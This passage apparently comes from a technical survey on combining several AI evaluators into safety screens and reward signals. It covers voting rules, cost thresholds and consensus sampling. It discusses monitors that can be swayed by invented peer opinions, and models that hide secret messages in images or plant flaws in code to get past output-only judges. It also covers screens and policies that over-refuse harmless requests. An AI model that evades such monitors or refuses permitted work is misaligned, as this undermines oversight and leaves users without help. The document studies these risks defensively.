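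*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar region of plausible reward models, but measures it using the model's responses before reinforcement learning. Its analysis assumes that the preference data came from that model. With a dataset like UltraFeedback, the method could treat the policy's usual responses as familiar even if the reward model learned mostly from other models' writing. Yu and colleagues' best-of-K penalty for unfamiliar responses has a related limit, because it depends on which responses the developer uses to define familiarity.

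### Updating the judges during training

The developer can also update the reward models using responses from the current policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward model, so that errors have less time to accumulate. If people label some of the policy's new responses, they can correct a shared habit such as overusing lists, which reweighting the old judges could not do. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and left open whether ensembles help as much when developers retrain them during policy training.

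Retraining changes the judges, so the old capacity may no longer suit them. Five reward models trained on the same new labels may become more accurate but more alike. The developer would need to measure their joint errors again on fresh responses and reconsider the weights the capacity assigns to groups of judges.

A more systematic approach would update the whole set of weightings as evidence arrives. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a set of possible evaluators and chooses the action with the best worst-case value. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the update keeps the value the agent would have received in them as a fixed amount in each evaluator. This stops the agent from reversing its plans the way the developer did after the audit in section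 three, but a discredited judge's score would still affect the choice. Aryal and colleagues tested the agent only on small decision problems in which actions don't change the situation it faces next, whereas each update in language-model training changes which responses the judges score next.

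## Safety evaluators that pass or block

Training needs a score for every response, but a safety screen needs a decision: release the response, block it or refer it to a person. Each evaluator usually votes pass or fail by comparing its own score with a cut-off. The Choquet integral of votes of 1 and 0 is the weight of the group S that passed the response, so a capacity v and a threshold λ state the whole rule:

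$$\text{release if } v(S)\ge\lambda$$

### Voting rules as capacities

With the example capacity and a threshold of 0.5, a response needs a pass from judge 3, the safety evaluator, and from at least one other judge. Any higher threshold requires all three judges to pass it. At 0.2, a pass from judge 3 alone is enough, and so are passes from judges 1 and 2 together. No threshold gives majority rule, because judges 1 and 2 together have the same weight as judge 3 alone. Majority rule can be had by giving each judge a weight of 1/3 and setting the threshold at 2/3.

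Suppose each judge passes any ibuprofen answer that it scores at 5 or more. Judge 3 fails the dose answer, judge 1 fails the avoid answer, and all three judges pass the general answer. Majority rule releases all three answers. A rule that requires a pass from judge 3 and at least one other judge releases the avoid and general answers, and a unanimity rule releases only the general answer.

A developer can also write the release decision as a capacity that gives weight 1 to every group of evaluators whose approval is sufficient for release and 0 to every other group. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) explains that game theorists call this a simple game and call the sufficient groups winning coalitions. With five evaluators, there are 7,579 such rules, excluding those that always or never release.

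| Rule for three judges | Smallest sufficient groups | Is the 0–1 capacity convex? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Any two judges | No |
| Judge 3 plus any other | 1 and 3; 2 and 3 | No |
| Judges 1 and 3 must both pass | 1 and 3 | Yes |
| Unanimity | All three | Yes |

If two groups are each sufficient, their weights add up to 2, so convexity requires their overlap to be sufficient too. A convex 0–1 capacity therefore has a single smallest sufficient group. Each member of that group has a veto, and no other vote counts. *Bipolarization of posets and natural interpolation* (2008) calls these capacities unanimity games and notes that every other capacity is a linear combination of them, with the Möbius masses as coefficients.

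However, convexity doesn't restrict pass-or-fail decisions once the developer can choose a threshold. The example capacity is convex, yet with a threshold of 0.5 it gives the rule "judge 3 plus any other". A convex capacity with a suitable threshold can give any rule under which an extra pass never changes the decision from pass to block. To construct one, the developer gives each group of judges a weight that rises whenever a judge joins, keeping every sufficient group above every insufficient one. The developer then stretches the scale until each weight is at least double the next one down. The order of the weights stays the same, so a threshold between the insufficient and sufficient groups gives the same decisions. The capacity is convex because the union of two groups that don't contain each other weighs at least as much as both put together. Convexity matters when the panel combines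 graded scores.

### When a high score means harm

Many safety evaluators score harm, so a high number is bad. A convex capacity applied to harm scores returns the lowest weighted mean in the core, which is the most reassuring estimate the core allows. A cautious developer needs the highest one, which comes from the dual capacity:

$$\bar v(A)=1-v(\text{all judges not in }A)$$

Galand and Perny note that the dual of a capacity is concave exactly when the capacity is convex. In the example, judge 3 has a weight of 0.2, but its dual weight is 1 − v({1, 2}) = 0.8, the most it can have in the core.

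Suppose the harm scores are (1, 1, 8), so only the safety evaluator reports a serious problem. The original capacity gives 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4 and the dual gives 1 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.6. To check the dual's result, we can subtract each harm score from 10 to get safety scores of (9, 9, 2). Their value under the original capacity was 3.4, and 10 − 3.4 = 6.6.

The dual of a voting rule gives the groups whose objections are enough to block. If release requires every judge, any single objection blocks. If release requires judge 3 and one of judges 1 and 2, then judge 3 can block alone, and judges 1 and 2 can block together. Majority rule on an odd-sized panel is its own dual. Copying a unanimity rule from pass votes to harm flags is a mistake, because the screen would then block a response only when every evaluator flagged it.

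### Unsafe outputs released and safe outputs blocked

Suppose each of five evaluators passes 10 percent of unsafe outputs and blocks 5 percent of safe ones, independently of the others. Releasing an output only if all five pass it lets through 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, of the unsafe outputs, but blocks 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent, of the safe ones. The third column of the table assumes that each evaluator still passes 10 percent of unsafe outputs, but that all five fail together on 5 percent of all unsafe outputs.

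| Passes needed, out of five | Unsafe released, independent errors | Unsafe released, 5% joint failures | Safe blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 5.00% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.13% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 7.4% | 0.003% |

When evaluators tend to miss the same unsafe outputs, requiring all five to pass an output instead of a majority barely reduces the number of unsafe outputs released, but it blocks nearly 200 times as many safe ones. Errors on safe outputs can also be correlated, in which case requiring unanimity blocks fewer safe outputs. If all five evaluators object to the same ones, it blocks only 5 percent of safe outputs.

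Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity on 492 database queries written by language models. Juries of up to six models accepted a query only if every member judged it correct, and the researchers checked the answers by running the queries on ten databases. The best single reviewer's acceptance rate was just under 40 percentage points higher for correct queries than for wrong ones. Unanimous pairs and trios did slightly better. Juries of four or five let few wrong queries through but also accepted fewer correct ones. The choice of members also mattered, and juries that included the two strongest models were often among the best. The study didn't compare unanimity with majority voting.

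An intermediate rule may be better than either. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models recognized over 96 percent of valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 percent of the invalid items. Letting any four models block an item raised this to 30.9 percent, while passing 95.5 percent of valid items. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so among 1,000 items the four-vote rule would block about 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones. The right number of votes depends on the panel, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find it.

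Their judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7 percent of the time, so a rule and its dual can give different results in practice. With all 14 votes in, blocking on four objections is the same rule as releasing on eleven passes. When votes are missing, the rule that counts passes treats each missing vote as an objection, so it blocks more often.

A fair comparison must also hold the rate of false blocks fixed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) paired two guard models, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each set to flag 1 percent of harmless requests. Blocking a request when either model flagged it raised the rate of false blocks to 1.8 percent and missed 108 of the 344 requests that the pair should have caught. With stricter cut-offs that brought the rate back to 1 percent, this rule missed 163. Averaging the two models' rankings missed 133 at the same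 rate. But averaging helped only this pair out of 21, and it hurt every pair that included the weaker Llama Guard 3.

Estimates of false blocks based on individual evaluators can be far too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, estimated that a stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60 percent of harmless prompts, but measured 83 percent when the safeguards ran together.

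Evaluators can also influence one another. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open-weight models on six sets of safety questions. Working alone, the models wrongly flagged an average of 36.4 percent of benign items. A majority vote reduced this to 21.6 percent, but it would have been 8.6 percent if the models' errors had been independent. Hu and Qu then showed every model the same six invented peer opinions before it voted again. When the peers abstained, the majority flagged 43.0 percent of benign items. When the peers called the items unsafe, the majority flagged all of them, including a question about how to gut a fish.

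The models followed 75.3 percent of pushes towards "unsafe" but only 16.8 percent of pushes towards "safe". These models were fairly small, and a test of commercial models found large differences among them. Still, it seems wise to collect all the votes before any evaluator sees another's verdict, especially under a veto rule, where one swayed evaluator is enough to block.

### Letting the costs set the threshold

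How pessimistic the rule should be depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe output than to block a safe one. Suppose 1 percent of outputs are unsafe and the five evaluators' errors are independent. Over 10,000 outputs, requiring four passes instead of three stops 0.81 more unsafe outputs on average and blocks 212 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe output is at least 262 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Requiring all five passes stops only another 0.045 unsafe outputs and blocks another 2,016 safe ones, so releasing an unsafe output would have to be about 45,000 times as bad.

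With the joint failures from the table, the two ratios rise to about 1,700 and 584,000. They rise even though evaluators that fail together are more dangerous, because a stricter vote can't block unsafe outputs that every evaluator passes. The developer would do better to work on a separate check. The ratios also depend on how common unsafe outputs are. If half the outputs were unsafe, all four ratios would be 99 times smaller.

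A developer who doesn't know the error rates can apply the costs to a range of probabilities. Say that releasing a safe response gains 1, releasing an unsafe one loses κ, and withholding a response gains nothing. If p is the probability that the response is safe, releasing it is worth p − κ(1 − p), which is at least zero when

$$p\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) applies this condition to the lowest probability in a set to decide whether a model should answer a question. That probability must reach 50 percent for a loss of 1 and 95 percent for a loss of 19.

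For a panel of judges, each weighting in the core can be read as a set of probabilities about which judge is reliable. The total weight of the judges who pass a response is then the probability that it is safe. The capacity gives the lowest value of this probability across the core, and the dual gives the highest. With κ at 1.5, the threshold is 0.6. The developer can release a response if the lowest value is at least 0.6, block it if the highest is below 0.6, and refer everything else.

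| Judges who pass the response | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | Release |
| Judge 3 and one other | 0.5 | 0.9 | Refer |
| Judge 3 alone, or judges 1 and 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Refer |
| Judge 1 alone, or judge 2 alone | 0.1 | 0.5 | Block |
| None | 0 | 0 | Block |

This keeps doubt about the judges in the capacity and the severity of harm in the threshold, where they belong. A developer who lowers the group weights because harm would be severe, and then raises the threshold for the same reason, counts the severity twice. The calculation still assumes that one judge is right, so it gives unanimous approval a probability of 1.

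When rejected queries are referred to a person who can still approve them, a false block takes some of the reviewer's time but need not lose the answer. Ullah and Serwadda give this as a reason to prefer unanimity. But referring only the cases where judges disagree misses some mistakes. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined 27 fact-checks in which a panel of three judges reached a definite verdict although the evidence conflicted. In 13 of them, two judges outvoted one that had identified the conflict, so referring split votes would have caught these. In the other 14, all three judges agreed on the mistaken verdict. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes passing a case to a stronger judge when the current judge has low confidence in its verdict. This could catch some unanimous mistakes, though not those made with high confidence.

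### Bland answers and refusals

A pessimistic screen can favour answers that say little. On the ibuprofen question, only the general remarks passed under unanimity, though the panel rated both other answers higher on average. Refusals are an extreme case, because they normally pass evaluators that look only for harm. With the five evaluators above, a system that replaces blocked answers with refusals would refuse 22.6 percent of safe requests under unanimity and about 0.1 percent under majority rule.

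It is less clear whether pessimistic scoring also teaches models to refuse. In the ensemble experiments described earlier, policies trained for factual accuracy left numbers out of their news summaries, a form of blandness, but this also happened under other rules. No published study appears to compare refusal rates between policies trained on the mean and on the minimum of the same safety panel.

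Manchingal and colleagues provide indirect evidence that models agree more easily on refusals than on other answers. They fine-tuned five versions of each of three language models and let a model answer only when its versions agreed closely enough. The Gemma versions agreed on an answer for 97.2 percent of harmful prompts but 38.4 percent of benign ones. For Llama the figures were 71.6 and 30.4 percent, and for Qwen 33.2 and 22.8 percent. The agreed answers to harmful prompts were correct refusals. But there are many ways to answer a benign request and only a few ways to decline it, so a rule that rewards agreement could favour declining even when declining is wrong.

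Developers can measure this by running the complete screen on harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, one of the datasets Hu and Qu used, contains questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Adding an evaluator that marks needless refusals as failures would also help, but giving it a veto would make the panel block even more responses. It may be simpler to include the harm of a refusal in the penalty for a false block.

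### Abstaining when models disagree

Manchingal and colleagues call their system a credal language model, after "credal set", the term for a set of probability distributions. The five versions share a fixed base model, and each adds a different adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest that any version gives it. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every alternative, a condition called interval dominance. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that no other answer dominates.

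If the versions give answer A a probability between 50 and 70 percent and answer B between 20 and 40 percent, the system commits to A. If the ranges are 40 to 70 and 30 to 50 percent, it returns both. On multiple-choice tests, the models committed on 73 to 91 percent of questions, with 89 to 98 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced the passage that a question was about, the models committed on only 4 to 8 percent of questions in one reading test, down from 31 to 48 percent, without any tuned threshold.

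The same rule, interval dominance, can compare responses scored by a panel. Based on the lowest and highest means from section three, the avoid answer dominates the general answer but not the dose answer. A screen using this rule would discard the general answer and refer the other two to a person, so a cautious system that can abstain doesn't always favour the blandest answer.

Adding another adapter can only widen the ranges, so it never makes the system less cautious. But the adapters share a base model, and Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that an error in that model can remain even when they all agree.

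Some dangers are invisible to any judge that reads only the output. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or plant a flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore use the probabilities with which several models would have produced an output. Their algorithm takes k models, of which the developer believes at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. It repeats these steps for up to R rounds:

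1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Return the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.

If no round returns an output, the algorithm abstains. Suppose three models give an output probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.30, and s is 2. The mean of the two smallest is 0.03 and the mean of all three is 0.12, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.03/0.12, or one quarter. It never accepts an output that only one of the three models could produce.

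The average of the s smallest values is the CVaR rule from section four, with probabilities in place of scores. Consensus sampling therefore uses a Choquet integral with a convex capacity, and its pessimism gives a guarantee. In one round, the chance of returning a particular output is the average over all k models multiplied by the acceptance probability, which leaves the average of the s smallest values. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and over R rounds gives

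$$P(\text{unsafe output})\ \le\ R\times(\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models})$$

If the safe models produce an unsafe output one time in a million and R is 4, the risk is at most four in a million, whatever the other models do. The bound holds for every possible set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. How often depends on the safe models' overlap, which is how much probability they place on the same outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R, or 35 percent for 10 rounds and 4 percent for 30. The algorithm also rejects an excellent answer that only one model would give, because it can't distinguish it from a malicious one.

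Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with two ordinary sources and one that hid an invented credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Separately trained language models may have almost no overlap on long responses, which would make the algorithm abstain nearly always. It is better suited to short or tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

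*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reduces abstention by tossing a coin after the last round. Half the time the algorithm still abstains, and otherwise it returns one of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance. Kalai and colleagues' bound doesn't cover these outputs, since a harmful model may have supplied every candidate. Their bound also applies to one prompt at a time, so the risk can build up over repeated use.
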